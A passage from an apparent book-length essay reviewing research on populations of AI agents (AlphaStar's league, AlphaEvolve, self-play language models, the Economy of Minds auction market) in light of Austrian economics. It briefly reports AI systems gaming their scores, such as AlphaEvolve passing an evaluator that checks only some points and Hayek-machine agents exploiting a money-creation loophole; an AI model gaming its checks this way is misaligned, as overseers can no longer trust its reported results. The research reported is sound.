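Experiments with real AI copies support the concern about starting points. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) tested 16 instances of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on a 101-by-101 grid with hidden payoffs. In each of 15 rounds, every instance chose a square and then saw its own payoff and those of three neighbours. Without further instructions, the instances tended to start in the centre of the grid. Adding one sentence telling them to choose their first square at random improved the group's payoff by more than three times the difference between the best and worst networks of neighbours.

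The networks made a difference only after this change, and then the ones that spread information fastest did best. People had shown the same pattern in an earlier experiment by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts. This is the opposite of Zollman's result, but in this task, unlike his, a player learned something from trying any new square. Whether to limit communication therefore depends on the problem, while making copies start in different places looks like a fairly safe precaution that takes few resources.

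Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026), in *From Solo to Social Learning*, tested whether agents with separate interests would do better. Ten copies of a model played a bandit with 25 options for 100 rounds, each trying to maximise its own reward. In some groups, a copy could pay to see what another had just chosen and earned. In 93 per cent of comparable cases, the option that a copy of gpt-oss-20b took from another was better than the best it had found itself. But the group soon concentrated on a few options and stopped trying the rest. Per unit of text processed, it earned about half as much reward as copies working alone. Two other models gained no clear advantage from watching colleagues either.

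A simple algorithm that favoured little-tried options earned more when it could observe others, so the information itself was useful. To make the copies explore, Jha and colleagues required them to try something new in a random 15 per cent of rounds, but these copies still did no better than copies working alone.

Separate rewards did not produce variety here because the copies were not competing with each other. An option gave each copy the same reward however many others chose it, so a copy lost nothing by choosing a popular one. Kitcher's prize-seekers spread out because they have to share a prize, and a planner could imitate this by reducing the reward for a crowded option.

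### Diversity against ability

Which agents are used may matter as much as how they divide the work. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, placed 2,000 points on a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each agent in their simulation is a rule made of three step lengths. An agent with the rule 1, 4, 11 looks one place ahead, then four, then eleven. It moves whenever it finds a higher value and stops when none of the three steps leads to one. The agents take turns, and each starts where the previous one stopped.

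With steps of up to 20 places, there are 6,840 possible agents. The ten that did best alone reached an average value of 93.5 as a group, while ten picked at random reached 96.1. The best agents tended to have similar rules, so they got stuck at the same points. Individual ability also varied little. In one run with shorter steps, the best agent scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3, so including weaker agents lowered the random group's average ability only slightly.

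Hong and Page also proved that for some group size, a random group will beat a group of the best agents from a large enough pool. The theorem requires that no agent ever makes a solution worse, that no agent always finds the best solution, that for each solution except the best there is an agent that can improve it, and that one agent is better on average than all the others.

Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, gives a counterexample to the theorem and shows that it also needs the condition that no two solutions are equally good. She argues that the corrected version is trivial, using an example with six types of agent. A group of 50 agents picked at random from the six types will almost certainly include every type, and together the six types always find the best solution. The best 50 agents from a pool of 10,000 will almost certainly all be copies of the single best agent,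 so they get stuck wherever one copy would. Thompson adds that this result is no use to employers, because they don't hire from a pool of clones.

She also repeated the simulation with groups whose rules differed as much as possible. These groups did worse than a typical random group, so she attributes the original result to randomness rather than diversity. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* describes a separate replication, which concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models are not reliable evidence of when it does.

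Thompson's objection is less damaging in the case of AI, because a developer can choose between a million copies of the best model and a mixture of weaker ones. But the theorem also assumes that many copies of an agent do no better than one, which Thompson points out rules out any intelligent division of work. AI copies could do better than one on Hong and Page's circle by starting in different places. With 2,000 copies, one at each point, the population would certainly find the highest value at once, without diversity or rivalry.

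Copies that share a blind spot are less able to meet the condition that some agent can always find an improvement. On the circle, different starting points make up for this only because every point is known in advance, unlike the possible uses for a new fibre.

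## Competition inside one system with a fixed score: AlphaStar and AlphaEvolve

In some real tasks, as in Hong and Page's circle, nobody knows the best answer, but a computer can score any proposed answer. An *evaluator* is a test that scores an attempt and that the maker of the attempt does not control. Google DeepMind has built two well-known systems whose parts compete under an evaluator. AlphaStar (2019) learned to play the video game StarCraft II, where the evaluator is who wins the game. AlphaEvolve (2025) improves computer programs that an automatic test can score. Both are good evidence of how much internal competition can achieve once somebody has decided what counts as success.

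### Why an agent can go round in circles

In *self-play*, an agent trains against copies of itself, so its opponent improves as fast as it does. The method has produced very strong programs for chess and Go, but it can fail in games where no single strategy beats all the others.

Suppose an agent always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors and then trains against a copy of itself. It learns to play paper. Training against paper teaches it scissors, and training against scissors teaches it rock again. The fourth version plays like the first and would lose to the second, even though each version beats the previous one in every game. A developer who only compared each version with the previous one would wrongly see steady progress.

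One remedy, *fictitious self-play*, is to keep the old versions and train against all of them. If half of them play rock and half play paper, scissors only breaks even, because it beats paper but loses to rock. Paper does better, because it beats rock and draws with itself. As the agent keeps adding its best reply to the old versions, the mix approaches equal shares of rock, paper and scissors, which no opponent can beat on average.

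StarCraft II has similar cycles. Players gather resources, build an army and fight, and they see only what is near their own units. Roughly, an early attack beats a player who spends everything on growth, growth beats heavy defence, and heavy defence beats an early attack.

### The league

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how AlphaStar avoided these cycles. The team trained 12 agents in a league, and each agent began as a network that imitated human players. Three *main agents* were meant to play against people. In training, they played 35 per cent of their games in self-play and 50 per cent against past players from the whole league. The other 15 per cent were against old opponents they could no longer beat and against past exploiters.

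An exploiter is an agent trained only to find weaknesses in other agents. Three *main exploiters* played only against the main agents and their past versions, while six *league exploiters* looked for strategies that no agent in the league could beat. The training program regularly froze a copy of each agent and added it to the league, which had almost 900 players after 44 days.

The program usually chose an agent's past opponents with a probability proportional to (1 − x)ᵖ, where x is the agent's win rate against an opponent and p sets how strongly to favour hard ones. If p is 1 and an agent beats three opponents 100, 50 and 10 per cent of the time, it meets them in 0, 36 and 64 per cent of these games. This avoids wasting games on opponents the agent always beats. It also means the agent often plays against a rare strategy that defeats it, even though that strategy would barely affect its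 average result over 900 players.

When a main exploiter had beaten all three main agents in more than 70 per cent of games, or had run out of time, the program stored a frozen copy and reset the exploiter to the network trained to imitate human players. The exploiter then had to start again and find a new weakness, which kept the league supplied with new attacks.

The exploiters and the main agents were rivals in the Austrian sense, because they acted on plans that could not all succeed. A single owner can evidently set up such a rivalry. But training gave each agent different weights, so AlphaStar is a better model for a population that lets its copies diverge than for one that keeps them identical.

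The final main agents ranked above 99.8 per cent of officially ranked human players. Their opponents did not know whom they were playing, so they could not study AlphaStar and return with a counter-strategy. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the matches did not directly measure how well AlphaStar would resist such counter-strategies.

### What each part of the league contributed

The researchers also trained simpler versions for less time, on one map and with one of the game's three races. The table compares ways of choosing opponents when the league had only main agents. Elo is a rating of playing strength. The last column gives the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

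| Training opponents | Elo | Worst win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Latest copy only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past players equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past players, favouring the hardest | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half latest copy, half hardest past players | 1,540 | 71% |

The agent that played only its latest copy was nearly as strong as the one that played a mix of opponents, but it forgot how to beat some of its earlier versions. Agents that played only past opponents forgot less but learned more slowly.

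The exploiters, which actively looked for weaknesses, evidently helped more than a varied collection of old opponents. Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824, a total gain of 284 points. By the paper's formula, a player with that lead wins at least two games in three. The researchers also compared whole leagues, using the best mixture of players from each, and the score rose from 6 per cent to 35 per cent and then 62 per cent with the same additions.

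However, much of the variety came from people. An agent trained without human games reached a rating of only 149, below the 418 of a very easy opponent built into the game. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight on the ground. If it builds aircraft, it will do worse at first because it does not yet know how to use them, and it is very unlikely to stumble on the thousands of steps needed to use them well. To get around this, AlphaStar's agents imitated 971,000 recorded human games and were sometimes rewarded for following a build order from one of them.

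A plant manager who wonders about steelworks slag faces a similar difficulty, because the first trials reduce output and give little sign of what might follow. The league could refine a strategy once some agent had a rough version of it, but human players had already found many of the rough versions. Another DeepMind program, AlphaZero, mastered chess and Go without any human games, so this need for outsiders is not universal.

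### Language models that train against themselves

*SPIRAL* (2025) used self-play to train language models on two-player language games and found that their reasoning improved on other tasks too. Self-play kept producing gains, while training against a fixed opponent failed.

In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 26 new games, because earlier projects had run short of games. A small model first learned to imitate a larger model playing against itself, which raised the small model's average on 13 reasoning tests from 45.5 to 62.5. The small model then played against itself, which raised its average to 64.9, so most of the improvement came from imitating the larger model. The model that wrote the games could not change the code that awarded the rewards. A model from a different family also programmed each game independently from the same description, and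 the researchers rejected any game for which the two versions gave different results.

In other systems, such as *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model writes its own tasks and learns by solving them, with no outside data. In *Survive or Collapse* (2026), Pu, Weng and colleagues tested what keeps this kind of training stable. Their model wrote short programs and tried to predict their output. A filter ran each program twice and admitted it only if it worked and gave the same result both times. With the filter, accuracy rose from 14 per cent to between 67 and 71 per cent. Without it, accuracy fell below 1 per cent under every reward they tried.

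One of those rewards had copies of the model judge one another. The model answered each question 16 times, and an answer got a higher reward when more of the others agreed with it. Without the filter, the answers agreed almost completely within about 200 training steps, and nearly all were wrong. With it, rewarding agreement worked almost as well as rewarding correct answers. Agreement among copies can therefore be useful, provided that something outside them has screened the questions.

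Even the stable runs eventually stopped improving, because fewer than 1 per cent of the model's proposed tasks were still usable. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that the problems stopped becoming more varied early in training. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) traces one cause to the solver. Once the solver answers a problem the same way every time, it either always succeeds or always fails, and the problem-setter gets no reward either way. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that some models cycle between types of problem from one round to the next, so each round looks varied but the problems repeat over the course of training.

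Running several independent copies does not reliably help. *PopGen* (2026) describes five experiments in which four separately trained agents could each settle on any of four meeting places. Only one group covered all four places, and in another all four agents chose the same one. Four random choices would cover every place only about 9 per cent of the time, so these results don't prove that the agents were drawn to the same answer. Either way, a planner who wants every option tried should assign the options.

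Keeping old opponents has helped language models too. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had a model write programs that fight for control of a simulated computer. Programs developed against a single opponent could together beat or match 283 of 294 human-written programs, but each one alone beat only about 28 per cent of them. When each new program had to face all the earlier champions, the programs became better against a wide range of opponents. Programs from separate runs also came to behave more alike. This may mean that they had found what works, but it would leave the population with fewer alternatives if the rules changed.

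### How AlphaEvolve works

Digital Red Queen combines a store of past opponents, as in AlphaStar, with a way of breeding programs that AlphaEvolve had made well known. In AlphaEvolve, a user supplies a starting program and an evaluator. The system then repeats four steps, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe as an evolutionary process:

1. It picks a parent program from a store, along with other programs as inspiration.
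2. A language model reads them, with their scores, and proposes a change to the parent.
3. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it.
4. The new program enters the store with its score and may become a parent later.

AlphaEvolve's forerunner, FunSearch, used a similar loop. Google DeepMind (2025) describes the 2023 work on FunSearch as the first time language models had helped discover new and provably correct knowledge on an open scientific problem. FunSearch changed a single function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of suggestions from a small model. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of suggestions from a fast Gemini model and a more capable one.

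The store is partly based on MAP-Elites, a method that sorts programs by how they behave and keeps the best of each kind. A store that kept only the cheapest way of spinning the heat-resistant fibre would throw away a clumsy first attempt with slag. MAP-Elites could keep it as the best slag method so far, and a later change might make it the cheapest of all.

AlphaEvolve is closer than AlphaStar to a population of identical copies, because the same two language models, with fixed weights, write every proposal. The programs compete for places in the store, and much of the variety comes from showing the models different programs.

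### What it found

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4-by-4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best general method, based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work, needed 49. Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer in about 75 per cent and beat it in about 20 per cent. For example, it arranged 593 spheres in 11 dimensions so that they all touched a central sphere. The previous record was 592.

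AlphaEvolve's engineering results saved Google money. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines let the company use an average of 0.7 per cent of its computing capacity that would otherwise have gone unused. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, and another of its programs sped up an important calculation in training Gemini by 23 per cent, which cut the total training time by 1 per cent.

In a later trial, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) tested the system on 67 problems. It rediscovered the best known answers to most of them and improved several. On one problem, which asked for small sets of points with a certain geometric property, it did worse than the best known construction when given no hints. When the researchers told it that a set of a particular size was possible, it immediately came much closer, and it eventually matched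 the known result. The formula for the size may have held a clue to the method, but the assurance that a better answer existed may also have helped, and nobody can give entrepreneurs in an open market that assurance.

Georgiev and colleagues thought AlphaEvolve was good at finding results within reach of existing mathematics but poorly suited to problems that need deep new insights. They were judging one tool in 2025, and AI systems that write proofs work differently. They also found that expert users got much better results than other users, because AlphaEvolve makes full use of whatever advice it receives.

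The approach also works without Google's software. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system with a similar design, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 tests. Tamulevičius, a Google engineer, has since announced that AlphaEvolve is generally available to the company's cloud customers.

### What evolution added

Novikov and colleagues tested the evolutionary part by repeatedly giving the language model the original program instead of its improved descendants. With the same computing budget, the results were significantly worse on both matrix multiplication and the sphere problem. Letting a good model build on earlier successes evidently works better than asking it the same question many times.

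The simpler version in this test lost both the varied store and the ability to build on earlier work, so the test does not show how much the variety mattered. A fairer comparison would keep only the best program and improve it repeatedly. Other results suggest that variety helped. Performance fell when the researchers used a single small model instead of a mixture. Georgiev and colleagues found that using only the most capable model sometimes gave worse results than including a cheaper one, perhaps because the cheaper model suggested different approaches.

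Judging programs by several scores also helped, even when the user cared about only one. Novikov and colleagues suggest that programs that do well on different scores tend to work differently, so they give the model more varied examples. A single owner who adds scores they don't care about can apparently get part of the benefit that a market gets from people with different wants.

### How a search for higher scores loses variety

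AlphaEvolve leaves its language models unchanged, but some newer systems keep training the model on its scores while it works on a problem. Ordinary training of this kind raises the average score, whereas a discovery needs only one very good attempt. Suppose a safe change to a program always scores 10, while a strange one has a 1 per cent chance of scoring 20 and otherwise scores 0. The strange change averages only 0.2, so training makes the model less likely to try it, even though 100 strange attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of reaching 20 at least once.

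Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, found this narrowing in TTT-Discover, a system that trains in this way. They sorted its successful attempts on four mathematical problems into families by method. By the end, one family made up 82 to 93 per cent of them.

Their alternative adds five small sets of adjustable weights, called adapters, to one fixed model. Each adapter makes its own attempts, and an attempt earns a bonus if the five disagree about how to write it, which suggests that the model has not yet learned that part of the problem. The table gives the best score on each problem, where higher is better. It also shows variety as an effective number of families, converted from the researchers' measure. This number would be 3 if three families were equally common.

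| Problem | Best score, ordinary method | Best score, with adapters | Families, ordinary method | Families, with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocorrelation 1 | 0.6381 | 0.6406 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| Autocorrelation 2 | 0.8532 | 0.8563 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Packing 26 circles | 2.6302 | 2.6359 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Erdős minimum overlap | 2.6174 | 2.6167 | 1.6 | 3.1 |

Variety increased on every problem, and the best score rose on three of the four. On the first problem, 18 of the 30 best attempts used an idea that appeared in only one of the ordinary method's 30 best. But every gain in score was below 0.5%, and the researchers ran each problem only once, with a fairly small model. They also switched off a time-saving feature on two problems after finding that it lowered the scores. The evidence that the method preserves variety is therefore much stronger than the evidence that variety produced better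 answers.

The adapters all learned from the same attempts, and within two or three rounds of training they had become nearly identical. The researchers had to add a term to the training objective to keep them different. A unified AI population whose copies learned on the job could have the same problem if every copy learned from everything the others did.

### Who chose the score

AlphaStar and AlphaEvolve supply three of the five functions of rivalry: variation, testing and selection. In AlphaStar, exploiters provide variation, the game tests the players, and the frozen players and the rules for choosing opponents provide selection. In AlphaEvolve, rewritten programs provide variation, the evaluator tests them, and the program store and the rules for choosing parents provide selection. People or stored examples often have to help with variation.

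Unlike owners, the programs in AlphaEvolve and the agents in AlphaStar's league have no property to lose if they do badly. The league's rules did not even allow its main agents to be reset. Both systems still made discoveries, which counts against Mises's view that only people who risk their own property will move resources well, at least where a reliable test can show what deserves those resources.

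People had to supply the evaluators. Georgiev and colleagues could usually set up a problem within a few hours, but mathematicians had already stated those problems precisely. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. AlphaEvolve can also exploit a badly designed evaluator. For example, if a test checked a condition at only some points, AlphaEvolve might find an answer that passed at those points and failed elsewhere.

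People also considered things the score left out. The simulator scored programs on how well they used the machines, but Google's engineers knew they would have to repair the system when something went wrong. They chose AlphaEvolve over another machine-learning method for assigning jobs partly because they could read and debug the code it produced.

An AI population could write its own evaluators, but it would then need a way to tell good ones from bad ones. A second evaluator could score the first, but the population would have to choose that one too. Kirzner's planner has the same difficulty when adding another stage of search. In mathematics this regress often stops early, because a proof or a count settles the matter. It is harder to stop for the firm whose copies all believed that people wanted heavy fire blankets. If the copies told AlphaEvolve to maximise heat resistance, it might design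 an excellent heavy blanket, and the scores would not show that people wanted a light one.

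## Economy of Minds: auctions among instances of one model

AlphaEvolve's evaluator scores one finished program at a time. When several agents take turns at one job, a single score at the end does not show which agent deserves the credit. Prices might help, because the price an agent pays to take over a half-finished job is an early sign of what the work so far is worth. Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) built a simulated market on this principle in *Economy of Minds*, the closest existing test of whether copies of one model gain from trading with one another.

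All the agents in one of these societies use the same language model, whose weights never change. Each agent has two prompts (written instructions for the model), a fixed bid and a sum of virtual money. One prompt describes when the agent should offer to act, and the other describes what it should do. In some tasks the agents also have different tools.

### Bids and payments

At each step of a task, the model reads the work so far once for each agent and uses that agent's first prompt to decide whether the agent should wake. The agents that wake enter an auction. The highest bidder, chosen at random if there is a tie, then acts, for example by writing a plan or doing a calculation.

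The winner pays its bid to the agent that won the previous step. The first winner has no predecessor, so it pays the "house", which keeps the money. If the task yields a reward at that step, the agent that has just acted receives it. Let Wₜ be the wealth of the agent that wins step t, bₜ its bid and rₜ its reward. The program then updates two accounts:

Wₜ ← Wₜ − bₜ + rₜ

Wₜ₋₁ ← Wₜ₋₁ + bₜ

An agent's profit from a turn is therefore its reward plus the next winner's bid, minus its own bid.

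Suppose a planner bids 3 credits and writes a plan, and an executor then bids 5 and carries it out. Success pays 10.

| Outcome | Planner | Executor | House |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task succeeds | −3 + 5 = +2 | −5 + 10 = +5 | +3 |
| Task fails | −3 + 5 = +2 | −5 | +3 |

The planner gains 2 credits whether or not the plan works, because it sells the plan before anyone knows the outcome. A bad planner can therefore profit for a while. If the executor can complete only 40 per cent of the plans, it earns an average of 4 credits per plan but pays 5, so it slowly goes broke.

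This changes if a more careful executor joins, bidding 5.1 and waking only for the 40 per cent of plans that it can complete. The old executor now gets only plans that fail, and it soon goes bankrupt. After that, nobody buys the bad plans. The planner still pays 3 credits a turn but sells only 40 per cent of its plans, so it loses about 1 credit per plan and will go bankrupt too, even though no examiner has marked its plans.

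### Births and bankruptcies

The program also charges every agent rent from time to time, so an agent that never wins an auction eventually runs out of money. It removes bankrupt agents and creates new ones in two ways. In exploitation, as Qi and colleagues call it, the model makes small changes to a rich agent's prompts. In exploration, it rewrites the prompts of a bankrupt or poor agent to correct what went wrong.

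If an attempt at a training task bankrupts an agent, the program restores the other agents' wealth to what it was before the task and reruns the task without the bankrupt agent. The survivors therefore avoid losses they could suffer in a real market, but they also give up any gains from the failed attempt.

When a newcomer first wakes, the program sets its bid slightly above the highest bid among the other agents awake at that moment, so the newcomer always wins its first auction. This meets Hayek's condition that the majority must not be able to stop a few from experimenting, because no existing agent can keep a newcomer from having one trial.

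Because a bid never changes once it is set, the rule can let a worse agent displace a better one. Suppose an executor that succeeds 80 per cent of the time bids 5 and makes an average profit of 3 credits a turn. A newcomer that succeeds 60 per cent of the time enters at 5.1. It averages a profit of 0.9 credits a turn, so it survives, and it wins every auction in which both agents wake. The better executor earns nothing from these tasks while rent uses up its savings.

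Further newcomers should eventually correct the mistake. Each one raises the winning bid a little, and once the bid passes 6 credits, an executor that succeeds 60 per cent of the time loses credits on average. Qi and colleagues prove that when a situation keeps recurring, the highest surviving bid ends up within one newcomer's increment of the value of the best possible agent's turn. But that could take many newcomers, and the financial and cloud-computing societies trained on only 30 tasks or rounds each.

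The proof also assumes that whenever bids are too low, the program has some chance of creating a nearly ideal agent. This takes for granted much of what the Austrians dispute. If the model never writes a prompt that leads an agent to try steelworks slag, the auctions can at most find the best agent for spinning fibre by the old methods.

Qi and colleagues also tried letting the model write the bids, giving every agent the same bid, and setting bids in proportion to wealth, but the newcomer rule worked best. After training, the program stops all payments, births and bankruptcies, and uses the fixed bids only to choose which agent acts.

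### Results on five tasks

Qi and colleagues handicapped their agents to see whether a market could make up for it. In mathematics, each agent could only plan, execute or check, and the limit on how much it could write at a time averaged 128 tokens (about 100 words). In financial research, each agent had one of four tools. The societies had 10 to 17 members, according to *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026), an article for Harvard's Kempner Institute, where some of the researchers work.

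| Task | Economy of Minds | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B model (accuracy) | 57.0%, up from 15.9% | Single agent 51.9% |
| Mathematics, Gemma-2-9B model (accuracy) | 45.1%, up from 4.2% | Single agent 44.3% |
| Financial research (accuracy) | 60.0%, up from 45.0% | Single agent 45.0%; debate 50.0%; GEA 50.0% |
| Scientific research (accuracy) | Mean 8.5%, best 20.0% | GEA mean 1.8%, best 5.0% |
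| Chip design (energy × time, lower is better) | 39.3 | Single agent 43.1; DOSA 80.2 |
| Cloud data transfer (cost, lower is better) | Mean 673, best 657 | OpenEvolve 930; repeated attempts 999 |

The single agents had every tool and no handicap. In the debate, handicapped agents talked to one another without a market. GEA is a group of agents that have no handicaps and improve by sharing experience. DOSA is a design program that uses no language model, and OpenEvolve is an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve.

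In mathematics, the society's mean score was 43.9 per cent, 8 points below the single agent's 51.9, and only its best run, at 57.0, beat the single agent. Qi and colleagues identify these as the mean and best scores when they compare the system with altered versions of itself. Their main results give 57.0 with 3.36 in brackets, apparently a margin of error, so a reader would take it for an average. The single agent's 51.9 is the officially reported score for the model, which they did not measure again. John repeats the comparison between 57 and 51.9 without mentioning the mean.

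A developer could reasonably train several societies and keep the best, as long as they used separate problems to choose it. A fair comparison would then allow the single agent several attempts too. With the Gemma model, the lead is only 0.8 points, too small to mean much.

The market did make up for most of the handicap. The untrained society scored 36 points below the single agent, and an average run recovered 28 of those points. This matters for a large AI population because its copies will also have handicaps, since no copy can read everything at once or be in every factory. But making up for a handicap is different from making a group of copies more capable than one copy that can do the whole job.

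The financial and scientific tests each had only 20 questions, so one question is worth 5 percentage points. The society's lead over the debate in finance is about two questions, and smaller still using the mean of 52.5 per cent that Qi and colleagues report elsewhere. In science, the best score of 20 per cent is about four right answers and comes from the best of several training checkpoints.

The chip-design task was to find efficient ways of running 24 calculations on an AI chip. The society's result was half of DOSA's, where lower is better, but a single agent using the same model achieved about nine-tenths of that improvement.

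The best evidence for the system comes from cloud data transfer, where the agents rewrote a program that routes data between computing centres. The original program's cost was 1,035. The society's average cost was 28 per cent below OpenEvolve's with the same model, GPT-5-mini, so its lead does not depend on choosing the best run. It took 30 rounds, compared with OpenEvolve's 300, but each round that Qi and colleagues describe in detail contained 4 to 22 steps, so the difference in effort is smaller than it seems. The society also continued each time from its last working program, so some of its advantage over repeated attempts may come from building on earlier work, which AlphaEvolve does without a market.

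None of these comparisons shows what the same computing power would have achieved if used another way. In one scientific task, a society of 14 agents took only three steps, but it may have needed 42 wake-up decisions to choose which agents would take them. John reports that the team plans to compare societies against stronger models and against single models that think for longer, all with equal computing budgets.

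### Which parts of the market helped

Qi and colleagues removed parts of the market from the financial society and trained it again.

| Version | Mean accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full market | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| No auctions | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| No exploitation | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| No exploration | 26.0% | 40.0% |
| Single agent with all four tools | 45.0% | 45.0% |

Removing the auctions lowered the mean by 4.5 points, or about one question. Removing exploration lowered it by 26.5 points, so rewriting the prompts of failed agents evidently mattered far more than bidding for turns. Without exploration, the society did much worse than the 45 per cent it had scored before training. Copying rich agents without correcting failed ones seems to have narrowed or damaged the population, although a 20-question test cannot show why.

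This result favours an evolutionary explanation of the gains over an economic one. A central program could also rewrite prompts that fail and vary prompts that work. It would need some way to tell which agents had helped, and payments between agents might help with that. But Qi and colleagues do not report a version in which a central judge assigned credit and everything else stayed the same.

In mathematics they changed the amounts of money instead. Multiplying the rent by ten lowered the mean score from 43.9 to 41.8 per cent, cutting the reward to a fifth lowered it to 39.0, and quadrupling the reward lowered it to 40.9. The market therefore tolerates fairly large errors in its settings. The best runs' scores fell much further, from 57.0 to between 44 and 47, which suggests the headline run was unusually good.

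Another test added an agent with all four tools to the financial society. This generalist multiplied briefly around the eleventh task and then shrank back to a single agent, while the specialists in company filings and web search grew to between five and eight agents each. The LessWrong essay on unified minds would suggest instead that the generalist would take over. Qi and colleagues think that the generalist's prompt filled up with cautions about everything, while each specialist's prompt became more exact about one kind of mistake. If so, even copies of one mind can gain from a division of labour, because a prompt written to cover every job is less useful for each one.

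### What the societies learned

The clearest record of what changed comes from the scientific society. Over 40 training tasks, descendants of one executor took part in most of the successes. That executor's original prompt contained four general instructions, such as keeping track of units. Five generations later, the prompt had eight, including instructions to compare the number of equations with the number of unknowns before starting and, where possible, to substitute the answer back into the original equations.

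As the executor did more of its own checking, the society needed fewer separate checks. An early success, on a problem about superconducting circuits, took ten steps, with checkers repeatedly reviewing the executor's work. A later one, on purifying proteins, took three steps. The checkers were still in the society but did not activate. Nobody had told the society to shorten its procedure. Qi and colleagues note that they have not shown that any particular instruction produced any particular answer.

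This discovery is modest, since a good science student knows all eight instructions and the model could presumably have listed them on request. The society learned which instructions to give each agent, and when. It stored what it learned as written prompts, so the owner could give the same instructions to every other copy at once.

Something similar happened in chip design. On the hardest calculations, the agents kept arriving at a layout that holds each partial sum in fast memory until it is complete. Nobody had given them this layout as a template, and on some of these calculations they beat DOSA by a factor of more than ten. But chip designers already knew the technique, so it was probably in the model's training data. The market helped the agents use knowledge the model already had, which is valuable but isn't the same as discovering something nobody knew. The cheaper routing program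 is a better candidate for new knowledge, because it improved on the program the agents started with and a simulator confirmed the saving.

### Earlier economies inside computers

The payment rule dates from the 1980s, when the computer scientist John Holland designed systems of simple rules that bid for the right to post messages. Each winner paid the rules that had prepared the way for it. Holland called this the *bucket brigade*, after a line of people who pass buckets of water to a fire. In *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, Baum and Durdanovic (2000) write that Holland's systems never learned to chain many rules together to solve interesting problems. They blame unclear ownership. Because many rules were active at once and shared the reward, a rule could profit by being active at the right moment even if it did harm.

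Eric Baum's *Hayek machine* corrected this with stricter property rights. Each auction sold the whole problem to one agent, a small computer program. Only that agent could then act on the problem, collect any reward and sell the problem to the next agent. An owner could keep the problem by outbidding everyone else, at no cost because it would be paying itself. Agents could pass money to each other but could not create it. Starting from random programs, the machine learned to rearrange coloured blocks to match stacks 200 blocks high, while competing methods handled stacks of at most 8.

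Baum and Durdanovic also deliberately broke the machine's rules. When they left a way to create money, the agents learned to exploit it and neglected the blocks. When they chose winners by a lottery weighted by the bids, the machine never solved problems with more than six blocks. These experiments are stronger evidence than the tests in Economy of Minds that prices and property can matter inside a machine, because one change to the market ruined the result.

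The Hayek machine was closer to a real market in another way. Each rich agent created new agents, gave them starting capital from its own wealth and usually took a tenth of their profits. These agents did a simple version of the job done by the capitalists who Mises thought Lange had left out. In Economy of Minds, the program chooses which agents to vary and gives newcomers their money.

The two systems also treat newcomers differently. In Baum's *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996), new agents can enter the market only if they have a higher expected value than their direct competitors. This protects a good incumbent from a mediocre newcomer. Qi and colleagues' rule gives every newcomer a trial, which is better for an idea whose value nobody can estimate beforehand.

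Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Markets and Computation*, made a more ambitious proposal, which they called *agoric systems* after the Greek marketplace. These systems would let pieces of software own and trade computing resources such as memory and processor time. People would earn royalties from the programs they wrote, and other people would pay for the services they wanted. Miller and Drexler distinguished such a market from a program that simulates one to solve a scheduling problem. They noted that if one person owns the machine and all the software on it, the money simply circulates, though they hoped the prices would still help to coordinate the work. Economy of Minds is a closed market of this kind, as any market inside a self-sufficient AI population would be.

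### Prices without owners

Qi and colleagues draw on Hayek's 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, which is about sharing scattered knowledge, rather than his 1968 lecture on discovery. Their system mainly tested such sharing, but the knowledge was not very scattered, because the agents shared one model and mostly read the same record of the work.

The system does have some Austrian features. Two executors who want the same turn have incompatible plans, so one must give way. No planner decides the order of work. When a bid survives many bankruptcies, the owner also learns roughly what a turn of that kind is worth, which nobody knew before. Like Lange's board, the system can find such a price without private owners.

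But these prices measure only how much a turn contributes to a reward the designers have fixed. The price of platinum reflects many competing wants, whereas every bid in Economy of Minds serves the same end. If the designers reward agents for making brake pads from the heat-resistant fibre, high bids will show which agents help make good brake pads. No bid can show that the fibre would be worth more in a blanket, because no agent is buying it for one.

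Fixed bids also leave little room for what Kirzner called alertness. An agent can decide whether to wake, but it cannot raise its bid for an exceptional opportunity or lower it for a doubtful one. A new bid can come only from a new agent, and an old bid disappears only when its agent goes bankrupt. Qi and colleagues fixed the bids for a practical reason, citing Baum's finding that adjustable bids can cause speculative bubbles.

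The agents have no personal stake either. Under the system's formal rules, an agent acts on its prompts and what it observes of the task, not on its wealth, so an agent with one credit left would behave like one with a thousand. Agents that do badly still get fewer turns, so losses can redirect resources even when no agent fears them. A unified AI population could therefore let copies go bankrupt without training them to care about their own wealth, and so avoid the secrecy and divided loyalties that separate interests might bring.

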